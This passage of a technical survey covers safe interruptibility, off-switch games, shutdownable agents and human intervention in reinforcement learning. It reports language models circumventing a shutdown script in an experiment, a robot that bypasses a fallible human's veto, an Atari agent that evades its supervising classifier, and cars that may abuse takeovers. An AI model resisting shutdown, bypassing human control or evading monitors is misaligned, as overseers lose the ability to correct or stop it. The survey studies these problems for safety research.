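Reviewer 2 thought that filtering out every interrupted step was too strong, and asked what would change if the agents could communicate. The complaint is reasonable, because the filter discards so much data. If the agents told each other which actions they had executed, they could keep every step, but they would need the much larger tables of joint action learners. The final paper kept the filter. It also added a remark about global norms of communication, following Reviewer 1's point that cars of different brands might not exchange information.

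Reviewer 2 also asked for simple simulated experiments to see how much better the agents could do when operators were less hostile than in the worst case. The final paper has no experiments. A theoretical paper doesn't always need them, but even a simulation of the worst case might have exposed the faulty schedule. Over a million visits, two agents with two actions each would try the neglected joint action about 3.6 times under the repaired schedule and 0.4 times under the printed one.

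*How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a 2017 article from EPFL, proposed a practical test that would train the system in a simulation of the Swiss city of Sion and its shuttle buses, then install the trained algorithm in a self-driving car with a low exploration rate. That would be a sensible way to deploy it, but most of the learning would be over before passengers could interrupt, whereas the theorems concern agents that keep exploring while people interrupt them.

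### An adversary who distorts what the agent sees

In May 2018 the same circle released a preprint, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), that returned to a single agent and added an adversary. They pointed out that earlier work on interruptibility had assumed that the agent perceives its situation correctly and that people can interrupt it anywhere. The project was based in Rachid Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory at EPFL. A closely related master's thesis by Åslund (2018), with the same title, followed in June.

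In their story, a self-driving car listens to traffic reports on the radio. An adversary broadcasts false reports of jams on the main roads, so the car takes a small forest road, where someone is waiting to ambush it. If the car always takes the route it rates best, the adversary can predict where it will go. A car that sometimes chose another route would be harder to ambush, but its trips would take longer on average.

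The formal example has three states, and the operator can interrupt the agent only in state y.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| y | Reward 0.1, and the agent moves to z | Reward 0.1, and the agent moves to x |
| x | Reward 15, and the agent returns to y | Reward −1, and the agent stays in x |
| z | Reward −30, and the agent stays in z | Reward 16, and the agent returns to y |

The best policy is to take a in y and b in z. At some point, the adversary makes z look like y, so the agent takes a in z and loses 30 points at every step. A greedy agent never gets back to y, so the operator never has a chance to interrupt it.

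An agent that occasionally takes the other action will eventually escape, but the same randomness costs it reward before the attack. Leaving interruptions aside, the rewards in the example imply the following figures:

| Chance of taking the action it doesn't prefer | Average reward per step before the attack | Average number of steps to leave z during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.05 | Never leaves |
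| 1% | 7.86 | 100 |
| 3% | 7.47 | 33 |
| 10% | 6.99 | 1.1 |

The last row looks different because the best policy has changed. Åslund and colleagues note that this happens once the agent is random enough, and with these rewards the threshold is a chance of 1 in 30. Beyond it, accidentally taking action a in z loses too much reward, so the agent prefers b in y and usually goes to x. If it ends up in z, which now looks like y, it takes b and leaves. It escapes quickly only because b happens to be the way out in this example.

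Permanent randomness rules out the optimality that the 2016 definition requires, so Åslund and colleagues use the 2017 definition instead.

### What the 2018 paper proved

The paper's convergence theorem extends the work of Singh and colleagues. It shows that Q-learning, Safe-Sarsa and other algorithms can converge when the agent's randomness shrinks to a fixed level instead of to zero. The algorithms then reach the best values available to an agent with that much randomness. The theorem covers rules that choose actions by rank, but not the softmax rule in general, because softmax can have two different solutions.

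Another theorem shows that if the base policy never stops trying every action, the button can become reliable faster while the agent still explores infinitely. The button's failure rate can then fall as c′/n, where n is the number of visits to a state, rather than as c′/√n under the 2016 schedule. With c′ = 0.5, a press after 10,000 visits fails once in 20,000 times, compared with once in 200 under the 2016 schedule. This is a useful partial answer to Orseau and Armstrong's question about a faster θ, but it requires that the agent never become fully greedy.

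Random actions can be dangerous. A car that acts at random could drive off a cliff, for example. Åslund and colleagues propose ranking the actions by their Q-values and letting the probability of the lowest-ranked actions shrink to zero, which requires the designer to know how many actions could be dangerous. They also offer a rule that requires less knowledge of the environment and gives very bad actions a negligible probability. Under both rules, the remaining alternatives should be about equally likely, because the adversary could prepare for a single likely alternative too.

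They call an agent "virtuously safe" if it combines this kind of unpredictability with safe exploration, convergence and dynamic safe interruptibility. Their final theorems give two ways to build one.

The guarantees of convergence and safe exploration hold only before the attack, while the agent's observations are accurate. Afterwards, the agent ranks its actions for the state it appears to be in, so avoiding dangerous actions can trap it. Suppose b is the only way out of z, but the agent has stopped taking b in y because it was dangerous there. If the adversary makes z look like y, the agent will never leave z.

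Interruptibility has a similar weakness. In the model, the agent recognises an interruption because y differs when the operator has sent a signal. An adversary can hide that difference under the paper's definition of an attack, and the agent would then ignore the button. The paper also proves no minimum probability of escape, because it defines resilience by how evenly the agent spreads its random choices, not by what happens during an attack.

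The paper shows that an agent can keep exploring forever and remain interruptible under normal conditions. But it covers only a single tabular agent and contains no experiments, so it doesn't answer Reviewer 2's objections to the earlier work.

### Byzantine learning and later extensions

Åslund and colleagues suggested extending their model to several agents, operators and adversaries. They asked how many copies of the operator would be needed to cope with adversaries with a given amount of computing power. They also wanted safe versions of Sarsa(λ) and of agents with recurrent memory.

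By then, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui were also working on Byzantine-resilient learning, in which many machines train a model together and some of them may send arbitrarily bad results. If a server simply averages the results, one machine can badly distort the outcome. For example, if nine machines send 1 and a tenth sends −99, the average is −9. With Peva Blanchard and Julien Stainer, they published *Machine Learning with Adversaries* on this problem at NIPS 2017, the same conference as the interruptibility paper. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, with Sébastien Rouault, followed in February 2018. Both lines of research deal with participants who behave arbitrarily badly, whether machines that send false results or an operator who overrides an agent.

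A brief search of one preprint archive for extensions of dynamic safe interruptibility returned only the 2017 paper. No implementation of the proposed replay scheme or experiment applying the 2017 definition to deep multi-agent learning has turned up. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the search was narrow and other groups may have studied the problem under a different name. The drone study by Conrad and colleagues, from outside EPFL, combines neural networks with a signal that someone has overridden the agent, but it builds on the single-agent formalism.

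## Off-switch games: whether an agent wants to be stopped

An agent can be free of any bias from interruptions and still have a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose nobody has ever interrupted the warehouse robot, so its estimates are undistorted, but it has a manual that describes the red button and the people who press it. If the robot chooses whatever brings the most reward and expects someone to press the button when it rains, it may still gain by cutting the button's wire first.

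Conversely, the Sarsa agent in the two-state example obeys every press and never tampers with the button, but it avoids the place where people use it.

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems deal with the Sarsa agent's problem. A safely interruptible agent wouldn't cut the wire either, since cutting it earns nothing in the uninterrupted task. But the algorithms in the theorems behave this way because interruptions never enter their values. The theorems don't cover an agent that takes the button into account when it plans. (The off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues mixes the two problems, because its agents learn what the button does by trial and error.)

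### The game

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the planning agent's choice later in 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering some action a. The action is worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The human knows U but can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

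- It can act at once (a), bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch.
- It can wait (w(a)), which means announcing the action and letting the human either press the switch or allow the robot to proceed.
- It can switch itself off (s).

The payoffs, which count equally for both players, are as follows:

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
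| Wait, w(a) | 0 | U |
| Act at once, a | U | U |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

Let πᴴ(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot proceed when the action is worth U. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^{H}(U)\,U\bigr]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. Theorem 1 states that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In that case,

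$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\bigr\}$$

For example, suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +1 and stops it when it is worth −1, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. The incentive to wait, Δ, is therefore 0.4, the expected loss that the human's veto prevents.

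Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. By waiting, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative. It has no reason to switch itself off either, because waiting is at least as good.

The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If it thinks the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, where p is at least one half, then Δ is 1 − p. When p is 99 per cent, the veto is worth only 0.01.

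### A human who makes mistakes

Even a very confident robot has no reason to disable its off switch if the human is rational, but it could have a reason if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

They model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

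$$\pi^{H}(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

As β approaches zero, the human becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows, her choices approach coin flips. If the action is worth either +1 or −1, she makes the right choice with the same probability q in both cases. The robot's incentive to wait is then Δ = q − p, where p is the probability that its own best guess is right. So the robot waits only if the human is more likely to be right than its best guess.

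| β | Human chooses correctly | Δ if the robot is 60% confident | Δ if the robot is 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| Very large | 50% | −0.10 | −0.45 |

A robot that is 95 per cent confident that it is right would bypass a human who is right 88 per cent of the time. This follows from the robot's goal, not from a malfunction, because the robot expects the human to be better off if she can't stop it.

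Theorem 2 covers the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^{H}}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were triggered at random. The other term is the gain from a human whose choices depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human responds to the action's value. If μ is zero, the robot has no best guess to lose, so it waits for any human who is even slightly more likely to allow better actions.

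In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot does the most good when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. A designer might want to exaggerate the robot's uncertainty, but doing so makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

They also point out that the robot in their model can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

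### What the robot learns from a press

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the human tends to press the switch when the action is bad, so a press is evidence about the goal. By contrast, an agent that meets Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 definition of safe interruptibility learns nothing about its goal from a press.

Each treatment suits its own assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers specified the rewards correctly, so a press can't reveal a mistake in them. But suppose the designers forgot to penalize broken goods, and an operator stops the warehouse robot every time it throws a box. A safely interruptible robot will keep trying to throw boxes however often the operator stops it. A robot that is uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game, could infer from the presses that throwing boxes is bad.

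But the robot in the game may not defer to a bad operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human's choices have nothing to do with U, waiting is never better than the best alternative. If she presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth 0.1 in the example above and acting at once is worth 0.2, so the robot would bypass her. A safely interruptible agent would let her keep interrupting, because the 2016 definition has to hold for every operator, including a malicious one.

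Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Orseau and Armstrong's results "complementary to ours". They say that their own paper identifies when the best policy lets a human turn the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong's paper identifies when turning the agent off doesn't interfere with learning the best policy. That description is accurate, but neither paper covers an agent that both lets a human turn it off and learns the best policy despite being interrupted. The off-switch game consists of a single decision with no repeated learning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer interactions for future work.

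### Later versions of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the off-switch game by replacing the normal distribution and the particular model of human error with arbitrary ones. The group included Tom Everitt, who later worked on modified actions with Langlois, and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

One version of the off-switch game represents a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed, so that she wants what is worst for her instead of what is best. The probability of a reversal can differ between good and bad actions. The robot should therefore act at once, rather than wait for her decision, if it expects to lose more from mistaken vetoes than it would save from correct ones.

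This comparison takes the stakes into account. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, and the human chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time in either case. If the robot assumes the action is good, it is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the human. But on average, mistaken vetoes lose only 0.99 × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.10, while correct ones save 0.01 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.45, so the robot should wait even though the human is less reliable.

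Wängberg and colleagues list four approaches to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from one's designers: making agents indifferent to intervention, keeping them ignorant of it, making them prefer shutdown, and making them uncertain about their goal. They place Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper under indifference but pursue only the approach based on uncertainty, so their analysis builds on the off-switch game rather than on safe interruptibility.

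Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial to model human error as a human sometimes trying to make herself worse off. They also want the robot to learn the human's preferences, whereas earlier versions gave it a belief about them. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot uses these to estimate her utility function and how uncertain the estimate is, then acts, does nothing or defers to her.

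Their main result agrees with the original. If the human is rational, the robot never has a reason to bypass her, and if she makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and the three methods used to approximate that uncertainty gave similar results.

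Benavoli and colleagues also add a cost of communication. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences gains nothing by asking a rational human, so any cost makes it bypass her. In the example with payoffs of +1 and −1, if asking her costs 0.05, the robot stops asking once it is more than 95 per cent confident of her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues cite the original game and the 2017 analysis, but not Orseau and Armstrong.

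Other recent work treats the off switch as a case of an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose goal it has to infer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does this by attaching an on-or-off instruction to every act the human might prefer. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot take turns, and what the robot infers from a human action depends on how the human would have acted with other goals. Human actions in these models give the robot information about the human's preferences, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's interruption policy gives the agent no such information.

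*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an extension of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, in which even an agent that shares the human's goals may resist shutdown if it has private information. The human can act sensibly on what she knows and still be wrong about something the robot has seen. The paper's own model addresses when people should use a limited capacity for oversight, and it doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences.

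*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a robot that can enable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot tries to preserve the human's power to pursue her own aims. In a numerical example, this power scores 100 while the robot is active and 90 while it is paused or destroyed, plus 1 for each enabled button as long as the robot exists. For some parameter values, the robot enables the pause button but not the destroy button, because destruction is permanent. It enables the pause button because the button itself adds to the human's power, not because a press would give the robot information.

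### How alignment researchers judged the 2016 result

Alignment researchers received the 2016 paper as a contribution to corrigibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, called it "a new angle of attack" when announcing it that June. According to MIRI, utility indifference was meant to stop agents from caring whether programmers changed their goals, and the new paper was meant to do the same for changes to their policies. MIRI described interruptibility as a formalization of only one part of corrigibility.

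Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a co-founder of MIRI, called the paper groundbreaking in *Interruptibility*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, but complained that some media coverage had misunderstood it. He wrote that the paper's method doesn't solve the general problem of an AI that tries to prevent its own shutdown, because it changes only what happens after an actual interruption, and an agent might foresee an interruption before it had ever experienced one. He added that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

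He describes the method loosely when he says that after an interruption the algorithm should update as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. Neither Q-learning nor Safe-Sarsa adjusts the reward. But his objection about foresight doesn't depend on this detail, because it applies to any agent that includes the button in its plans and chooses the best policy given that people will press it. His point about an agent's own code is outside the 2016 model, which has no action that rewrites the learning algorithm.

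Language models now provide some evidence on foresight. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. They were responding to a warning rather than to an earlier interruption in the task, although the experiment can't show what their training had taught them about unfinished work.

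Thorstad doubts that this shows a general tendency to resist. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in the three models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad mentions Orseau and Armstrong and the off-switch game as formal work that people have used to argue that shutdown need not be difficult, but he doesn't develop either model.

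Koen Holtman, a computer scientist who has written several papers on corrigibility, gives the 2016 paper more credit than Yudkowsky does. In comments on an online forum, he calls its design correct, and more general than a 2017 design by Armstrong and others that he says works only in a particular case. He regards the 2016 design as another version of Armstrong's indifference methods. He criticizes the paper for being mathematically hard to follow, never discussing how to build the interruption mechanism, and not relating its results to the criteria Soares and colleagues set out in 2015.

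Those criteria, as Thorstad lists them, require more than tolerating a shutdown. The agent should accept or assist attempts to turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. A safely interruptible agent meets at most some of these criteria. It acts as though no interruption will ever come, so it has no reason to mend the button's wire if it breaks, or to go around the wire if the shortest route to the boxes runs over it. Holtman's "correct" is therefore fair if it refers to the definition Orseau and Armstrong chose, but not if it refers to corrigibility as Soares and colleagues described it.

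Holtman also answers the objection about foresight. In his designs, the agent maximizes utility in a model of the world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent could know all about its button and still plan as though nobody would press it. As long as it kept planning that way, foresight would give it no incentive to interfere. He is less satisfied with the approach behind the off-switch game, because the agent becomes less corrigible as it learns more. The table above shows why, since Δ falls as the robot's confidence rises. He suggests limiting how much the agent can learn, but says he knows of little follow-up work on this.

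### Shutdown as a matter of preference

Elliott Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents starts with an agent that understands its shutdown button. In 2024, he proved that under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to cause one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) tries to remove both preferences.

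Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean everything that happens until the agent shuts down. He proposes training agents to prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent might prefer making three paperclips in two steps to making two in two steps, but it would have no preference between either of these and making one in a single step. With some further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet, this implies that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up merely to change how likely it is to shut down at one time rather than another.

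His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the start.

| Choice | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices within each column, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both, and allows it. Neutrality doesn't require a correct goal, unlike Orseau and Armstrong's approach, or a human whose judgement the agent trusts, unlike the off-switch game.

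Thornley's argument doesn't use the 2016 definition. His agent has no interruption policy, shutdown ends its trajectory permanently, and the proof concerns what the agent prefers, not what its values converge to. His conditions also don't cover how interruptions during training affect what an agent learns. Before training has made it neutral, an agent trained by policy gradients could therefore learn to avoid places where people often stop it.

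The two kinds of agent are still similar, because both ignore how likely people are to stop them. Thornley extends neutrality to a rule under which the agent adds up its utility over all possible trajectory lengths, without weighting them by probability. In one of his examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. If a dollar counts equally whether the agent shuts down before or after that step, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would invest even with a 99 per cent chance of shutting down first, although investing would then earn only 3 cents on average. The warehouse robot accepts a similar loss when it keeps going out in the rain.

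A neutral agent considers what would happen at every possible shutdown time, rather than acting as though it will never shut down, so it has some reason to leave things in order. This partly addresses the problem of scheduled interruptions, which Orseau and Armstrong left open. A robot that knows it will shut down at two o'clock would count the benefit of having put its box down by then. But it would give two o'clock no more weight than any other time, so it still wouldn't plan around the schedule as its owners would like.

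Thornley acknowledges that neutrality doesn't prevent every kind of resistance. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site, so he suggests providing several ways to shut it down. An agent might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its power, and so expect to make more paperclips when it resists successfully. The comparison within columns would then no longer favour allowing shutdown. He expects such an agent to put few resources into resisting, because succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

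*Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the experimental work on his proposal to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make agents perform considerably worse, and that the arguments for a catastrophic shutdown problem are not yet strong enough to justify this loss of performance.

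## How reinforcement learning otherwise treats human intervention

Off-switch games concern agents that reason about their own shutdown. Most engineers who let people override a learning agent worry more immediately that an untrained robot might break something or spend hours on unproductive attempts. *UniIntervene* (2026) suggests that, for robots learning under human supervision, the wasted hours are the bigger problem.

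A car is learning to drive with a safety driver on board. It earns 10 points for reaching its destination through the town centre and 8 for taking the ring road. On half its trips through the town, the driver brakes at a crossing, and the car loses 2 points for the delay. The town route then averages 9 points, still more than the ring road.

A safely interruptible car would learn to value the town route at 10 and take it. A car that maximizes the reward it actually collects would also take it. So if the car learns to avoid the town, the reason is how its engineers chose to treat the braking, not the lost time.

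### A limit on unsafe behaviour

One approach is to set a limit. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step alongside the reward, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar V^{\pi}\le\delta$$

Here V is the expected total reward, V̄ is the expected total cost and δ is the limit on that cost. Suppose each intervention by the driver has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.2 per trip. The car can then drive through the town on 40 per cent of its trips, which gives an average reward of 8.4.

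Algorithms commonly solve such problems by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and adjusting the penalty until the agent respects the limit. In this example the penalty settles at 2, where the two routes are equally attractive. Because the constraint works through this penalty, the car learns to avoid the driver's interventions as far as the limit requires.

More often, the constraint limits the number of crashes rather than interventions. But if a driver prevents every crash, none are recorded, and the constraint has no effect on the car. The car might then crash as soon as the driver leaves.

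Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this problem by changing the data the learner receives. An automatic supervisor hands control to a backup policy whenever the learner proposes an action that looks riskier than the backup's own choice by too large a margin. In the learner's data, the proposed action then leads to a dead end with a reward of −1, instead of to what actually happened. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on these data will learn to avoid actions that trigger the supervisor.

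Wagener and colleagues then ask how well the learned policy performs without the supervisor, which is close to the question behind the 2016 definition. If π̂ is the learned policy and π* is the policy they compare it with, they prove that

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$$

P(π*) is the probability that the supervisor would ever step in if the agent followed π*, and ε is the learning algorithm's remaining error. Orseau and Armstrong require such a gap to close completely. Wagener and colleagues accept one that grows with the supervisor's tendency to stop good behaviour, and describe it as what is given up to keep the agent safe. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the bound rules nothing out once P(π*) reaches one half, which is how often the driver brakes in the town.

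### A filter on actions

A shield is a program that blocks any action that would break a safety rule or make a later breach unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield from the rule and a rough model of the environment before training begins. In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in each second, so the shield stops the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

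The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can correct the agent's choice afterwards. Suppose the agent is a car and the shield corrects "drive on" to "brake". The car updates its estimate for braking with the reward r that followed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two possible updates for driving on, the action the car originally chose. The car can record a punishment for it, or it can record r, as though driving on had led to that reward.

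If the car credits r to driving on, it has no reason to avoid the shield, because it rates driving on and braking equally. But the car isn't safely interruptible, since it may well drive on if someone removes the shield. It has learned the best policy given a permanent shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues intend. They prove convergence by treating the shield and the environment as a single MDP, and they say the shield must stay in place after training.

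The punishment discourages an action, but it needn't discourage the car from visiting the place where the shield corrected it, because Q-learning values a state by the best action available there. If the car can slow down at the crossing without punishment, the crossing keeps most of its value and the car keeps driving through the town. But if a nervous driver brakes whatever the car does, punishing the car each time would lower the value of every action at the crossing, and the car would switch to the ring road.

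In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the initiation function, which determines when to interrupt the agent, depends on the situation and not on the action the agent is about to take. Most work on shields and overrides assumes that the intervention depends on the proposed action, so the agent can avoid it by proposing a better one.

If a shield offers the agent only safe actions, it never has to correct the agent, but the agent may still avoid states where its options are limited. In the two-state example from 2016, a shield that forbade action a in s₂ would make going there worth at most 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.5. Staying away is worth 1.8, so even Q-learning would avoid s₂.

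Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block with a deep Q-network. The shielded car, which was not punished for actions the shield corrected, never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing when the simulation ended. In a separate test on a 15-by-9 grid, only the agent that proposed three actions in order of preference and received no punishment found the best path. Agents that were punished, or that proposed only one action at a time, found worse paths.

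Shields have since become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow that fits in an ordinary Python script and automatically generates the model of a small grid world. The agent then trains with a version of PPO that restricts it to actions the shield permits.

### A person in place of the rule

A shield needs a safety rule that someone can write down. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used a person's judgement instead. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched an agent play an Atari game and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a large negative reward. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

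With this supervision, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received the penalty without the blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were.

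The penalty also solves a problem that the 2016 theorems avoid by letting the button sometimes fail. Saunders and colleagues wanted the agent never to take a catastrophic action. But if a person always blocks an action, and the agent learns only from the actions it takes, its estimate of that action's value never changes and the agent may keep trying it. The penalty lowers the estimate without the agent having to take the action.

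In Road Runner, an agent also learned to get around its supervisor. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points, so the incentive to die came from the game's scoring, not from the penalty. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the classifier didn't recognize deaths. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

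They also estimated how much of a person's time the method needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples of these attempts, for a total of about 4.4 hours. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted them only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days, so an agent that learns to avoid intervention also makes it harder to train the next supervisor.

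### A demonstration to copy

Interactive imitation learning treats the driver's braking as a demonstration of what the car should have done. The simplest form of imitation trains a policy on recordings of an expert. A small error can then take the car into a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes further errors, and the total loss can grow with the square of the length of the trip. DAgger, a method from 2011, reduces this growth to linear by having the expert provide the right action for situations that the learner reaches. In HG-DAgger, a later variant, the expert decides when to take over.

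After each round, the car fits its policy to the collected data D, which pairs each state where the driver was in control with the action he took. A typical objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

This objective contains no reward, so the car has no incentive to avoid the driver or to seek his help. It learns to brake at the crossing, and it keeps taking the town route unless the driver has also shown it the ring road. He intervenes less often as the car learns to drive more like him.

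Imitation still conflicts with the 2016 definition of safe interruptibility, because the interruption policy becomes part of what the agent learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a malicious Adam who brakes to teach another car bad habits. If his own car learned by imitation, he could teach it to brake for no reason.

Some recent robot-learning methods use the driver's actions without requiring the robot to copy them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called HIL-SERL, which stores the corrections in the robot's memory and learns from them off-policy. This is much closer to safe interruptibility. An off-policy critic typically updates its estimates towards

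$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\,Q(s',a')$$

where the next action comes from the agent's own policy. This is Safe-Sarsa's target with an average over actions in place of a single sample. Off-policy actor-critic methods use it so that they can learn from old data, and it also keeps later overrides out of their estimates. The 2016 guarantee doesn't follow, because these methods use neural networks and may not explore enough.

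### A penalty to minimize

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use the safety driver to explain what is wrong with imitation. If he slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car shouldn't simply learn to slam on the brakes. It should learn not to get into that position. People are often better at spotting a mistake than at correcting it, so Luo and colleagues ignore the task's reward and learn from the timing of the interventions:

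$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the driver takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Bigr]$$

The car now learns to avoid being interrupted, which safe interruptibility forbids. Leaving discounting aside, a trip through the town is worth −0.5 and a trip by the ring road is worth 0, so the car takes the ring road. It would do so even if the driver braked on only one trip in a thousand, because this objective gives no reward for taking the better route.

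Off-policy learning doesn't prevent this, and Luo and colleagues use an off-policy algorithm. The 2016 argument holds only if interruptions don't change the rewards. Suppose we subtract 1 from the reward for entering s₂ in the two-state example whenever an interruption follows, which happens half the time. Entering s₂ is then worth at most 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so Q-learning stays in s₁, which is worth 1.8.

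An agent may also learn to seek intervention. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained simulated cars without any reward from the environment, using values that favour the human's actions over the car's. These values describe how well the car and the human do together, so the car can do well by making the human drive. The researchers warn that it may "deliberately abuse human intervention", for instance by heading off the road to make the human take over. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to prevent agents from seeking intervention.

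To counter it, Li and colleagues charge the car a cost at the first step of each takeover, based on the angle between its action aₙ and the human's action aₕ:

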